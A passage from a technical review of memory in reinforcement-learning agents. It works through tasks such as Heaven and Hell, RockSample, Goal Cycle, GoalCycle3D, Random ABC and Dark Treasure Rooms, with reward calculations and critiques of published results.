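Rewards that don't depend on the cue can also hide whether an agent used it. In Passive Visual Match, the agent sees a colour, collects apples for a while and then must pick the square of that colour from three. With memory lengths above 120, transformer agents chose correctly only slightly more often than LSTM agents, and both stayed close to the one-in-three chance rate. The transformers still earned much more total reward because they collected more apples. Longer episodes contain more apples, so the bonus for the right colour makes up a smaller share of the reward.

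### What trained agents achieved

Baisero and Amato tackled credit assignment by giving the training algorithm information that the agent lacks. They used an actor-critic method, which trains two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the present situation. Training makes a move more likely if the critic's estimate rises after it, counting any reward the move earned. Only the actor runs after training, so the critic can use hidden facts, such as the location of heaven, without revealing them to the agent.

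If the critic receives only the full state s, training doesn't reinforce the visit to the priest. The state contains the agent's position and the location of heaven, but not whether the agent has visited the priest. At the fork, the true value is close to 1 if the agent knows where heaven is and 0 on average if it has to guess. The critic receives the same state in both cases, so its estimate can't rise when the agent learns where heaven is.

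Baisero and Amato prove that such estimates are generally biased. Two histories can lead to the same belief about the state but to different behaviour afterwards, for instance because the policy reacts to the order in which it saw things. Their true values then differ, although a critic that sees only the state must value them equally on average. If the critic receives both the history h and the state s, the bias disappears, because

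V(h) = E[V(h, s) | h],

where V(h) is the expected return after history h and the average runs over the states that are possible given h.

They compared three critics, which received the history, the state or both, on eight tasks with 20 training runs each. In both versions of Heaven and Hell, only the agent whose critic received both learned the task at all. In Memory-Four-Rooms, the agent with the history critic did as well as that agent, while the one with the state critic failed. Agents that could use only their last two or four observations and actions also did poorly.

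The difference between the two tasks fits the analysis of credit assignment. In Heaven and Hell, the priest is at the end of a branch that leads away from both exits, whereas in Memory-Four-Rooms an agent can come across the beacon while looking for an exit. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the tasks also differ in their rewards and observations. The state critic isn't always a handicap. In Car-Flag, where a car on a line has to visit an information flag before it chooses an end, the state critic did well and the history critic failed.

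In *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Esslinger, Platt and Amato (2022) changed the memory instead of the critic. Their agent, DTQN, feeds its last 50 observations into a transformer that estimates the future reward for each possible action, then takes the action with the highest estimate. They compared DTQN with an LSTM version and a memory-free baseline on Heaven and Hell, Memory-Four-Rooms and several other tasks.

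The memory-free baseline's success rate never exceeded 50% on any of these tasks, which is the rate for an agent that always reaches an exit but guesses which one. DTQN learned faster than the LSTM agent and ended up performing better on nearly all the tasks. In the Gym-Gridverse tasks, the LSTM agent's success rate sometimes collapsed soon after the agent began to learn, and in one task it took up to a million steps to recover.

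Esslinger and colleagues give exact figures for Memory 7×7, an easier relative of Memory-Four-Rooms. It has a single hallway with beacons at the southern end and two flags at the northern end, so only the colours change. These are the success rates over five training runs, with standard errors:

| Version of DTQN | Success in Memory 7×7 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 75.2% ± 7.2 |
| Without information about the order of observations | 85.5% ± 3.7 |
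| Trained only on the last step of each stretch of history | 56.3% ± 14 |

A rate of 75% is halfway between guessing and perfect play. If every failure was a wrong guess, the agent knew the colour in about half of the episodes. Results may also have differed widely between runs, since a standard error of 7.2 over five runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 16 points. With so much variation, the gap between the first two rows could be due to chance. The gap does suggest that the agent doesn't need information about order, which makes sense because the beacon means the same thing whenever the agent sees it.

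The transformer's attention weights, which measure how strongly it draws on each stored observation, give a more direct view of its memory. In one episode the trained agent passed a yellow flag before it had seen a beacon and kept going. It then found a red beacon, gave that observation a high weight at every later step and went to the red flag. This is the desired behaviour, but as Esslinger and colleagues acknowledge, researchers still disagree about how far attention weights explain what a network does.

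More recent work suggests that navigating with such a small view is still difficult in itself. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) selected tasks in which agents do better when they receive more information. The suite includes mazes in which the agent sees only the 3×2 cells in front of it and has to find a randomly placed goal. They left out a third maze they had built because it was too hard for all three memory-based methods they tested. These mazes have no bad goal, so they test memory for places rather than for the values of goals.

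### RockSample: when the cue can be wrong

The priest and the beacon are always right. In RockSample, which Smith and Simmons introduced in 2004 to test planning methods, the agent gets its information from a noisy sensor. It controls a rover on a grid with several rocks, each of which is good or bad with equal probability. In the version that Tao and colleagues use, the rover earns 10 for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for sampling a bad one and earns 10 for leaving the grid on the eastern side. Instead of moving or sampling, it can spend a step checking any rock from any distance. The check gives the right answer with probability

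a = ½ (1 + 2^(−d/D)),

where d is the straight-line distance to the rock and D is the largest distance possible in the grid. On an 11×11 grid, D is about 14.1. A check is then always right if the rover is on the rock, right 93% of the time from three cells away and right 75% of the time from the opposite corner.

One favourable check from the opposite corner raises the belief that a rock is good from 1/2 to 3/4, and a second raises it to 9/10. The numbers are the same for the noisy levers of Geiger and colleagues, where the good lever gave a reward three times out of four. With the rocks, though, the agent can get better evidence by moving closer to them.

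Sampling an unchecked rock is worth 0 on average. If the rover checks first and samples only after a favourable answer, the rock is worth 5(2a − 1), where a is the check's accuracy. This is 2.5 for a check from the opposite corner, 4.3 from three cells away and 5 on the rock itself. But walking closer delays later rewards, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a twenty-step detour reduces their value by 18%.

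Checking a rock takes time but carries no reward penalty. A check made on the rock itself takes one step and is never wrong, so a careful rover doesn't have to sample any bad rocks. Distant checks still help it decide which rocks are worth visiting. Some other tasks do penalize information gathering. In Shopping, one of Baisero and Amato's eight tasks, the agent loses 2 units of reward for asking where a hidden item is and 1 for moving.

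The rover needs more memory than an agent with a beacon. Eleven rocks have 2,048 possible combinations of good and bad, and fifteen have 32,768. The rover also has to remember how reliable its checks were. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) adds that it must remember which rocks it has already sampled. In that paper's version, the program places the rocks once per training run and redraws their quality at every reset. The network can therefore store the rocks' locations in its weights, but it needs its memory state to keep track of their quality.

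Tao and colleagues trained three kinds of agents with memory on grids with 11 and 15 rocks: a standard recurrent network, a recurrent network with an extra training objective for hidden information, and a transformer. Over 30 runs, all three did better than the memory-free baseline and worse than an agent that received the latest reading for every rock as part of its input. The three agents therefore still made errors because of how they stored the readings. A higher score than that of the agent given the readings is possible, though, because its input keeps only the latest reading of each rock, so a wrong reading from far away can replace a correct one from close up.

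## Goal Cycle and GoalCycle3D: finding and remembering the rewarding order of goals

In Goal Cycle, whether a goal is good depends on which goal the agent visited before it, unlike in Heaven and Hell, where one exit is good for the whole episode and the priest knows which. The Goal Cycle agent has to find the right order, either by trying goals and taking the penalties or by watching another agent, and then follow that order until the episode ends.

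### The rules of Goal Cycle

Ndousse and colleagues use a 13×13 grid with three goals, all identical yellow squares. The goals and some obstacles appear at random positions in every episode. The agent sees a 7×7 window of cells, which obstacles can partly block, and it can turn left, turn right or step forward. An episode lasts about 250 steps.

The first goal the agent enters in an episode always gives +1. After that, each correct next goal gives +1 and each wrong one gives −1.5. According to *Goal cycle environments*, a web page by the grid's designer, the program numbers the goals from 0 to N − 1 and rewards any move from goal x to goal (x + 1) mod N, so the last goal leads back to the first. The agent cannot see the numbers, and their positions change every episode, so it must discover the order and use it before the reset.

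With n goals there are (n − 1)! possible cycles. It doesn't matter where the agent enters the cycle, so we can fix one goal as the start, and the other n − 1 can follow in any order. That makes 2 cycles for three goals, 6 for four and 24 for five.

Take three goals, A, B and C. The agent enters A and gets 1. It then tries B, which is right half the time. A reward means that the order is A, B, C, and a penalty means that it is A, C, B, so after two visits the agent knows everything and need not make another mistake. The second visit is worth (1 − 1.5)/2 = −0.25 on average, so M visits bring M − 1.25. An agent that can't use what it found out loses 0.25 on average at every visit after the first, and its best plan is to enter one goal and stop. Over 16 visits, the first agent averages 14.75 and the second −2.75. (By the threshold from the two-goal grid, further visits pay only if the agent picks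 the right goal more than 60% of the time.)

The order of four goals takes longer to work out. Whether a move is correct depends on the goal the agent has just left, even if entering that goal was a mistake. Suppose the agent enters A and then B. If B was right, it tries C. If B was wrong, four orders are still possible. The agent returns to A, which is the correct next goal in two of them, and then tries C.

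| Hidden order | Visits and their results | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A +, B +, C + | 0 |
| A, B, D, C | A +, B +, C − | 1 |
| A, C, D, B | A +, B −, A +, C + | 1 |
| A, D, C, B | A +, B −, A +, C − | 2 |
| A, C, B, D | A +, B −, A −, C + | 2 |
| A, D, B, C | A +, B −, A −, C − | 3 |

After these visits, only one order fits the results. The agent receives an average of 1.5 penalties with four goals, compared with 0.5 with three. Each penalty replaces a reward of 1 with −1.5, so finding the order lowers the score by an average of 3.75 points with four goals and 1.25 with three.

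The two-goal grid kept memory for values separate from memory for places. Goal Cycle requires both together, because the goals look alike and the agent can tell them apart only by location. With three goals this is still easy, because there are only two possible orders, clockwise and anticlockwise. The agent needs only one bit for the order and a rough memory of where the goals are.

### How the agent learns the result of a visit

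The designer's page describes two ways for the agent to learn whether a visit was right: a reward input, as in RL², and the agent's own colour. The agent appears in its own window and in the windows of others, and its colour at step t is

colourₜ = blue · s(cₜ) + red · (1 − s(cₜ)), with s(c) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶜ).

The number cₜ is a running total of recent rewards. It equals 0.99 · cₜ₋₁ + rₜ when the reward rₜ is zero or more, and a penalty resets it to 0. Because s(0) is 1/2, the formula as printed starts the agent at an even mixture of red and blue, although Ndousse and colleagues describe the agent as turning from red to blue. The first reward makes it 73% blue. If the next reward comes twenty steps later, the blue share will have fallen to 69% before rising to 86%. A penalty returns it to 50%.

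The colour also reduces how much the agent has to remember. A reward input lasts for one step, but the colour still shows many steps later that the last visit went well, so the agent only has to remember which direction it was going around the cycle.

Ndousse and colleagues' networks take only the image as input, so their agents depend on the colour. The colour can be enough, since an agent shown on the designer's page, also trained from images alone, makes 16 correct visits in a row in one episode.

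EnvPool's *MarlGrid*, a recent reimplementation that includes a Goal Cycle task for a single agent, leaves the colouring off by default. Unless the user switches it on or adds a reward input, memory cannot help an ordinary image-based policy. When the colouring is on, its default decay is 0.95, compared with 0.99 in the original experiments. The trace of a reward therefore falls to 36% of its original size in twenty steps, instead of 82%, so the agent has to rely more on its own memory.

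### Learning beside experts

Ndousse and colleagues designed Goal Cycle to make exploring alone so unrewarding that agents would learn from others. They trained agents with an LSTM and PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard policy-gradient method), some alone and some in a grid with two experts. The experts were good at the task but weren't told the order, so they had to find it by trial in every episode.

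A beginner trained with a penalty of 1.5 learns to avoid the goals, so Ndousse and colleagues had to raise the penalty in stages to train experts. In the example they show, an agent trained for 81,920 episodes with a penalty of 0.5 and then continued with a penalty of 1. As in the two-goal grid, when the penalty is below 1, even an agent without memory gains more reward than it loses by visiting goals, so in the first stage the agent keeps visiting them while its memory improves.

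Without this preparation, agents trained alone entered one goal and stopped in every run, for a return of at most 1. Plain PPO agents trained beside the experts did no better, although they could see the experts follow the correct order. Ndousse and colleagues attribute this to policy-gradient training, which learns only from the agent's own rewards. The observer gets no reward when an expert succeeds, so it has little reason to represent what the expert is doing.

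They therefore also trained the network to predict the next image from the current one and the chosen action, penalizing the average absolute error. Experts move about in these images, so the network must learn something about how they behave to predict well, and it learns from every frame whether or not a reward follows. The extra loss has no term for copying the experts. A control version had to reproduce the current image instead of predicting the next one.

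Both versions helped, and prediction helped more on average. The main text reports that a majority of the five prediction runs beat the experts, which means at least three, but the exact number is unclear. The figure caption reports four out of five for the reproduction loss instead. Both could be true, although the caption may have the wrong name, because an appendix also labels the prediction agents as reproduction agents. Some runs reached expert level and others failed to learn at all, so the average doesn't describe either group.

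The successful learners beat their experts by letting them take the penalties of searching. They waited while an expert tried the goals, then followed once the order was clear. With three goals, this saves an average of 1.25 points per episode. The penalty gave agents an incentive to learn from the experts, and when Ndousse and colleagues removed it, agents searched for themselves. Weaker experts were still useful, but agents trained with them surpassed them in only one run in five.

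### What the followers had learned

Ndousse and colleagues next tested the trained agents, without further training, in three unfamiliar grids with new experts: Goal Cycle with four goals, a 17×17 grid with four rooms, and a 19×19 maze. The followers did better than both agents trained alone and agents trained to imitate recorded expert moves. They also did better than the original three-goal experts in the four-goal grid and the maze.

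Those experts did badly with four goals, where they ran into penalties again and again. A habit of the form "if clockwise fails, go anticlockwise" solves every three-goal episode but covers only two of the six orders with four goals. That would explain the result, though nobody has checked that the experts worked this way. A high score with three goals is therefore weak evidence of a general ability to find an order. (The rooms and the maze each contain a single hidden goal, so they test search and following, and say little about remembering an order.)

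Learning to follow experts eventually made one agent worse on its own. Ndousse and colleagues tracked this agent through a successful training run and regularly tested it without experts. At first it did well alone, so it had learned to explore for itself. After about 500,000 episodes, its score with experts was still rising, but its score alone fell. It had learned to follow experts when they were present and avoid the goals when they weren't.

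Switching at that point to a mixture of 75% solo episodes and 25% episodes with experts preserved both skills. The agent then did better alone than agents that had only trained alone, because those agents never got past the first goal. This is a single run, but it shows that an agent's score with experts present can improve while its ability to learn from its own visits gets worse.

### GoalCycle3D: an expert who leaves

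*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* introduced GoalCycle3D, a task in which the expert leaves partway through an episode. The journal version of the paper is *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023).

GoalCycle3D replaces the grid with a three-dimensional landscape and the goals with spheres of different colours. The spheres' positions and correct order change every episode, which lasts 1,800 steps. The agent gets +1 for the first sphere it reaches, +1 for each correct next sphere and −1 for each wrong one. After a mistake, it continues as though the wrong sphere had been its first. The reverse of the correct order is also correct, so with n goals, a random guess at a full order succeeds with probability 2/(n − 1)!, or one in three for four goals and one in twelve for five. The expert is usually a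 scripted bot that knows the order.

The agent also sees much further than in Goal Cycle. According to the supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission*, the agent's simulated laser scanner reaches 128 metres in worlds at most 37 metres wide, so only obstacles can hide a sphere. The scanner also detects the spheres' colours, and the network receives the last reward. In an empty world, the order is therefore almost the only information the agent lacks, and watching the expert is useful only because it reveals that order.

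An agent that knows how to find the order alone loses few points doing so. With four spheres, the second sphere it tries is wrong one time in three, and that mistake reveals the whole cycle. If the second was right, the third is wrong half the time. The agent therefore incurs two thirds of a penalty on average, or 1.3 points, while a bot that follows the full order in a four-goal game collects about 20 points.

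An agent that picks spheres at random averages a reward of 0 per visit with four spheres and −0.2 with five. The average is lower with five because the agent is right half the time just after a mistake but only a quarter of the time once it has committed to a direction. In one five-goal game, an expert bot that knew the full order scored 23.5 on average, and a bot that kept circling only four of the spheres scored 12.6. An agent that scores half as much as the expert may therefore remember most of the order.

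### Measuring recall

Bhoopchand and colleagues compare three scores for the same agent: A_full with the expert present throughout, A_half with the expert present for the first half of the episode, and A_solo without the expert. With E for the expert's own score, their measure of cultural transmission (the passing of knowledge from expert to agent) is

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E.

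A pure follower matches the expert while the expert is present and scores nothing after it leaves. Its A_full is E, its A_half is E/2 and its A_solo is 0, so its CT is 0.75. An agent that also remembers the order has a CT of 1.

The scale has two weaknesses as a measure of memory. An agent that reaches 80% of E when the expert stays throughout and 70% when the expert leaves halfway also gets 0.75, although it clearly remembers something. An agent that finds the order by itself gets a CT near 0 because the expert adds nothing to its score, so CT reflects dependence on the expert as much as recall.

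Both effects show up during training. In a small, empty world with four goals, the agent first learned to move about and then to follow the expert bot, and its CT rose to 0.75. Next it began to remember the order after the bot had gone, and CT approached 1. Finally CT fell back towards 0 while the score kept rising, because the agent now tested orders for itself and kept the one that worked. It outscored the bot, partly because the bot walked to the centre of each sphere when touching the edge was enough. Of these three stages, the last has the lowest CT, even though it is when the agent makes the best use of its own rewards.

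A second score measures recall more directly. The expert is present for 900 steps and absent for the next 900, and the agent's total reward over all 1,800 steps is divided by the expert's total over its 900. An agent that follows the expert perfectly but remembers nothing gets 1, and one that also remembers perfectly gets 2.

### Removing memory, the expert and the expert's absences

Bhoopchand and colleagues removed one component at a time and trained each version ten times in worlds with five goals. Without an expert, the agent learned to avoid the spheres. It also scored about 0 without the LSTM, or without an extra loss that trained the network to locate the expert.

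The agent without an LSTM scored 0, but this does not prove that the task requires memory of the order, because the agent also failed at things that need no such memory. An agent can follow the expert while it is in view without remembering anything, and even an agent alone can collect 1 point by entering one sphere and stopping. The LSTM may have helped the agent to track a moving expert or to learn at all.

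A cleaner comparison is between agents trained with and without expert dropout, because both have the same LSTM. With dropout, the expert disappeared and returned at random during training; without it, the expert was always present. Both agents learned to follow the expert, and the one trained without dropout learned faster, but only the one trained with dropout remembered the order of goals when the expert was gone. An LSTM makes recall possible, but the agent learned to use it to remember the order only when training included periods in which it needed to.

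*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* treats the always-present version as a stand-in for Ndousse and colleagues' method and concludes that their agents lacked recall within an episode. This can only refer to recall of a demonstration, because an agent that solves three-goal Goal Cycle alone has to remember the results of its own visits.

### How well the best agent remembered

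Bhoopchand and colleagues also adjusted the difficulty automatically for their best agent. The range of world sizes, obstacles, bot speeds and dropout rates widened when CT rose above 0.85 and narrowed when it fell below 0.75. Training took more than 300 hours, at about four million steps an hour.

This agent reached a CT of 0.85 on four-goal test tasks in empty worlds, with a human player's recorded routes as the expert. It did less well with five goals in these large worlds. In a smaller world with a bot as the expert, it remembered five-goal orders perfectly, however often the route crossed itself. With six goals and many crossings, it could still follow the expert but no longer remembered the order.

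The longest test lasted 9,000 steps, divided into ten blocks of 900, with the expert present only in the first. The agent kept scoring well for several blocks after the expert left, although no training episode had exceeded 1,800 steps. The agent trained without dropout failed as soon as it was alone.

Both directions of a cycle earn the same reward, so an agent that had worked out the order from rewards alone would have no reason to prefer the expert's direction. Bhoopchand and colleagues used this to check that the agent's information came from the expert. In 1,000 trials, the agent followed the expert's direction in every cycle it completed.

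It's less clear what the agent remembered. It could have stored the order of the colours or the route it had walked, and Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish the two. They suggest moving the spheres just as the expert leaves while keeping the order of colours the same. An agent that had stored a route would then walk to the wrong places.

The researchers also looked for individual numbers with a clear meaning in the agent's 512-number memory state. A simple classifier could tell from the memory state whether the expert was present, relying almost entirely on a few numbers they call social neurons. Another number, the "goal neuron", rises whenever the agent is inside a sphere.

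*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that the goal neuron's activity rises when the agent reaches a goal, regardless of the reward. This would help the agent keep its place in a sequence, but it doesn't indicate whether the goal was the right one or which comes next. Where the network stores the order remains unknown.

### Does following an expert count as using experience?

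In one sense, an agent that repeats the expert's order of goals a thousand steps later is using its history, because it saw the expert follow that order earlier. An agent following an expert who is still in view needs only its current observation.

But in a narrower sense, an agent uses experience if the results of its own actions change what it does. Bhoopchand and colleagues' best agent did poorly by this standard. It couldn't solve the task without the bot. When the bot demonstrated a wrong order and left, the agent kept repeating that order and collecting penalties, even though its network received each penalty as an input.

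The agent behaved this way because the experts in its training were almost always right, so it could rely on their demonstrations and rarely had to interpret a penalty after one. The automatic adjustment of difficulty probably contributed, since it made the tasks harder whenever the agent depended strongly on the expert. In a simpler experiment that varied only the size of the world, this adjustment kept the agent from ever reaching the final stage, in which it tested orders for itself. Bhoopchand and colleagues also chose the agent for their analysis partly for its high CT, which a self-reliant agent would not have had.

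Whether a learner retains knowledge after the expert leaves also depends on what it takes from the demonstration. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, simulated this in a 10×10 grid with four reward sites, worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 in an order that changed between simulations. Each learner had 20 episodes in the same grid and could watch an expert during the first ten. Some learners moved towards the expert, while others raised their estimate of the value of each move they saw the expert make.

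After the expert left, the second group performed as well as before. In the first group, the performance of learners without a map of the grid collapsed, and they did worse than similar learners that had never had an expert. Learners that moved towards the expert but also built a map and used it to rehearse moves kept improving and eventually did best of all. When Keßler and colleagues swapped two of the rewards as the expert left, the learners with maps recovered. These learners follow hand-written rules and store their values in tables, so the results show what copying can lead to, but not what a trained LSTM will do.

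Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, changed the training so that the agent can't rely on the expert for long. They adapted RL² to Goal Sequence, a 7×7 grid in which the agent sees only the 3×3 cells in front of it. In Goal Cycle, an agent that has found the cycle has nothing left to discover, so the hidden order in Goal Sequence doesn't repeat. The goals' positions and order stay the same for K episodes. In episode k, counted from 0, the expert is visible at each step with probability 1 − k/(K − 1). With five episodes, the probabilities are 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%, so the agent has to complete the last episode alone. The expert also makes mistakes, which gives the agent a reason to check what it sees against its own rewards. Bhoopchand and colleagues had suggested using such an expert because their agent trusted wrong demonstrations.

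At test time, Cook and colleagues replaced the expert with a copy of the agent that had already completed its episodes on the task. The newcomer had the same weights but an empty memory state, so it could learn from its predecessor only by watching it. The next newcomer then watched this one. Over several generations, the agents outperformed a single agent with the same total experience, which required adding their own discoveries to what they had copied. The agents did not have to work out whom to watch, because the program always picked the member of the previous generation with the best score in its last episode.

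Goal Cycle and GoalCycle3D keep the rewarding order of goals fixed for the whole episode, unlike ColorGrid, where the good colour changes partway through. An agent that never rechecks what it has learned can therefore still get a perfect score in either task, as long as its first source was right.

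## Random ABC and Dark Treasure Rooms: carrying goal values from one episode to the next

In Goal Cycle, an agent can use what it learns from a visit within the same episode. In Random ABC, a grid from Zheng and colleagues, an episode ends as soon as the agent touches one of the three objects, so what it learns about that object's value can help it only in later episodes.

### The best strategy in Random ABC

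The room is a five-by-five grid containing three objects, A, B and C. A series has 50 episodes of at most ten steps each. At the start of a series, the program draws each object's value uniformly at random, with A's between −1 and 1, B's between −0.5 and 0, and C's between 0 and 0.5. The values stay the same for the whole series.

Zheng and colleagues don't mention an observation window. The policy processes the current state with a small convolutional network, a type suited to images and grids, so the agent presumably sees everything in the room except the objects' values.

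B is never worth more than C, so a sensible agent ignores it. A is worth 0 on average and C is worth 0.25. An agent without memory should therefore always go to C, which earns an average of 12.5 over 50 episodes. But A is the better object in three series out of eight, and an agent that knew both values would earn

½ · ¼ + ¼ · ⅓ + ¼ · ¾ = 19/48 ≈ 0.40

per episode. The first term covers series in which A is negative and the agent takes C. In the second, A lies between 0 and 0.5, and the larger of two draws from that range averages 1/3. In the third, A is above 0.5 and averages 3/4.

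For comparison, Zheng and colleagues wrote a strategy by hand that visits A in the first episode, C in the second and the better of the two in the other 48. It earns 0 + 0.25 + 19 = 19.25 on average, and they correctly call it near-optimal. An agent can do slightly better, averaging 19.38, by skipping C whenever A is worth more than 7/16, since C then has less than a one-in-eight chance of being better.

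Exploring loses some reward here too, because the agent misses the 0.25 from C when it first visits A. If an agent tries both objects and then picks the better one with probability q, q must exceed 0.74 for it to do better than an agent that always goes to C.

### A reward function that remembers

The policy has no memory state and starts every series with random weights. A separate recurrent network, called the reward network, trains it with an artificial reward. A policy-gradient algorithm updates the policy's weights every four steps using this reward instead of the real one.

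The reward network learns over many series which artificial rewards lead a beginner to collect the most real reward. If η stands for its weights and θₜ for the policy's weights at step t, training moves η along

E[ Gₜ · ∇θ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · ∇η θₜ ],

where Gₜ is the real reward from step t to the end of the series, with later rewards discounted. The last factor measures how a small change in the reward network would have altered the policy's weights, and the middle factor measures how altered weights would have changed the probability of the move. A change to η is therefore reinforced if it makes moves more likely that come before high real rewards, even many episodes later. Tracing this effect through a whole series would be too expensive, so Zheng and colleagues trace it through five policy updates and let another recurrent network estimate the real reward still to come.

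In one series, A was worth 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1. The reward network learned to produce an artificial reward that favoured a visit to A in the first episode. In the second, it favoured whichever of A and C the agent had not tried yet. From the third episode on, it favoured A. It discouraged visits to B in every episode.

In learning curves averaged over 30 runs, agents with this reward came close to the handwritten strategy. Zheng and colleagues also plotted learners trained on the real rewards, with and without a bonus for rarely visited states. That comparison is uneven because those learners start each series untrained, while the reward network has already trained on many series. RL² is a fairer comparison, and it did better, because an RL² agent can already walk to an object in its first episode, whereas a policy trained with the reward network starts with random weights and first has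 to learn to walk. By the end of a series, the two performed about equally well.

### Where the memory is

The reward network's memory state records how much reward A and C each gave, and the policy's weights come to encode a tendency to walk to the better one.

Suppose an experimenter clears the reward network's memory state after episode 20 and leaves the policy alone. The agent should keep going to A out of habit until the artificial reward starts pushing it to test C again. If the experimenter instead gives the policy new random weights, the agent has to relearn how to walk, but the artificial reward should lead it to A without another test of C.

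Zheng and colleagues didn't run this experiment, but they replaced the recurrent reward network with one that receives only the current step, and performance fell. Performance also fell in Random ABC when they trained the reward network to maximize the return of single episodes. A first visit to A that yields a low reward reduces the return of that episode and helps only in later ones, so this objective penalizes the exploration that the strategy needs.

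Keeping the memory outside the policy has an advantage over RL². The artificial reward depends on where the agent goes, not on which action takes it there, so it still worked for new learners that had reversed controls, could also move diagonally, or used a different training algorithm. RL² did poorly with reversed controls because its weights encode the original controls.

The result also complicates the use of memory-free baselines, because a policy without a memory state can still carry goal values between episodes if its weights keep changing during the test. To rule out memory, an experimenter has to freeze the weights as well as remove the memory state.

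*RL³* (Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2023) instead keeps the memory in a table. It runs an ordinary learning algorithm alongside an RL² agent to estimate how much reward each action will lead to in the current task. The agent receives these estimates as extra inputs, together with counts of how often it has tried each action. The estimates persist across episodes and reset with each new task. They take up the same space however many episodes there are, and they don't depend on the order of the agent's experiences.

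Such a summary can lose information. Bhatia and colleagues point out that the estimates and counts are enough for perfect play when each lever's reward is 0 or 1, but levers with normally distributed rewards also require a record of how much the rewards vary. In their experiments, agents with the table earned more reward than RL² over long series and did better on tasks unlike those in training.

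MetaBFM, the method from *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, stores the rewards in a short list of numbers, z. It describes each state s by learned features φ(s) and chooses the z that brings φ(s)ᵀz closest to the rewards received so far. The policy then takes z as an input. In one test, the agent had to reach hidden goals in a part of the map that had contained no goals during training. It kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although it had trained on series of only three. The paper suggests this is possible because the estimate of the rewards doesn't depend on the policy's weights.

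### Dark Treasure Rooms

In Dark Treasure Rooms, which Norman and Clune designed, the agent moves around a nine-by-nine grid and observes only its own coordinates. Eight objects it can't see lie in random cells, and each gives a reward between ρ and 2 the first time the agent steps on it in an episode. In the main version ρ is −4, so many of the objects give negative rewards. The agent starts in the middle of the grid and has nine steps, on each of which it moves one cell or stays where it is. The objects keep their places and values throughout a series of ten episodes, so the agent has to remember both where they are and which ones were good.

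With ρ = −4, an object is worth −1 on average. Only a third of the objects are worth more than 0, and those average 1. If an agent steps on an unknown object and, when it is good, returns to it in n later episodes, it earns −1 + n/3 on average, so exploring increases its average reward only if n is greater than 3. For an agent that explores in the first episode, that means returning in more than a third of the nine remaining episodes.

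An agent that remembers nothing from earlier episodes can do no better on average than standing still, which earns 0, so a reliably positive average is evidence of memory across episodes. This isn't true of the version without traps, in which ρ is 0 and the series has six episodes. In that version, an agent without such memory can walk the same nine-cell route every time and find an average of 8/9 of an object per episode. Each object is worth 1 on average, so the agent collects about 5.3 over the series.

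### VariBAD, HyperX and First-Explore

Norman and Clune compared their method with RL² and two of its successors, VariBAD and HyperX. VariBAD trains one network to compress the agent's history into a belief, which consists of the means and variances of a few numbers. It trains a second network to predict rewards from this belief. If the rules of movement also vary between tasks, the second network predicts the agent's next states too. It can predict well only if the belief contains whatever distinguishes one task from another. The policy receives the belief along with the current state.

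*Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2021) introduces HyperX, which adds two bonuses to VariBAD's reward during training. The first is for unfamiliar combinations of state and belief. HyperX measures unfamiliarity by training a network to reproduce the output of a second network with fixed random weights and using its error, which is large for combinations rarely seen in training. The second bonus is for places where VariBAD's predictions are still wrong. Both bonuses shrink to zero by the end of training so that the finished agent pursues only the real reward.

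First-Explore has two policies, one for exploring and one for exploiting, that share a transformer and differ only in the output layer. In training, the exploring policy plays an episode, which is added to the transformer's record of the task. The exploiting policy then plays one episode with access to that record. An exploiting episode counts as good if its return matches or beats the best exploiting return so far in the series. An exploring episode counts as good if the exploiting episode after it beats that best return. The network learns to imitate the moves made in good episodes.

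After training, Norman and Clune test different numbers of exploring episodes, k, and keep the k that gives the highest total reward when the exploiting policy plays the remaining episodes. This requires no further training. In the rooms with ρ = −4, First-Explore explored for two episodes and exploited for eight.

### Scores with and without traps

The scores are average totals per series over five training runs. Norman and Clune also tried two milder kinds of trap:

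| Method | ρ = 0 | ρ ≈ −2.8 | ρ ≈ −3.5 | ρ = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 11.1 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| RL² | 7.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| VariBAD | 9.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| HyperX | 7.5 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Best possible without memory of earlier episodes | 5.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Returns needed to make a blind visit pay | none | more than 1 | more than 2 | more than 3 |

With ρ = −4, random moves scored −5.5, and RL² and VariBAD hardly moved. Both averaged 0.2, slightly above zero, so they may have occasionally found a treasure and gone back to it. HyperX moved more, but mostly over cells it had already visited.

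Even mild traps caused this. With ρ ≈ −2.8, a blind visit loses only 0.4 on average, and two return visits make up the loss, yet none of the three other methods reached a fifth of First-Explore's score.

First-Explore's 2.0 also slightly exceeds what perfect exploration in a single episode could earn. Nine steps uncover 8/9 of an object on average, so one exploring episode and nine exploiting ones earn at most (8/9)(−1 + 9/3) = 1.78. The median of the five runs was only 1.8, so the lead is slim. By the same formula, two perfect exploring episodes could earn up to 2.96, so First-Explore still has room to improve.

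Norman and Clune illustrate one room in which the agent used its memory of earlier episodes. The agent found a treasure two steps from the start in the first exploring episode and another at the top of the room in the fifth. In the next exploiting episode, it went to the near treasure and then straight to the far one. The shortest route to both takes exactly nine steps, so a wrong turn would have kept the agent from reaching both in that episode.

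### Ray Maze

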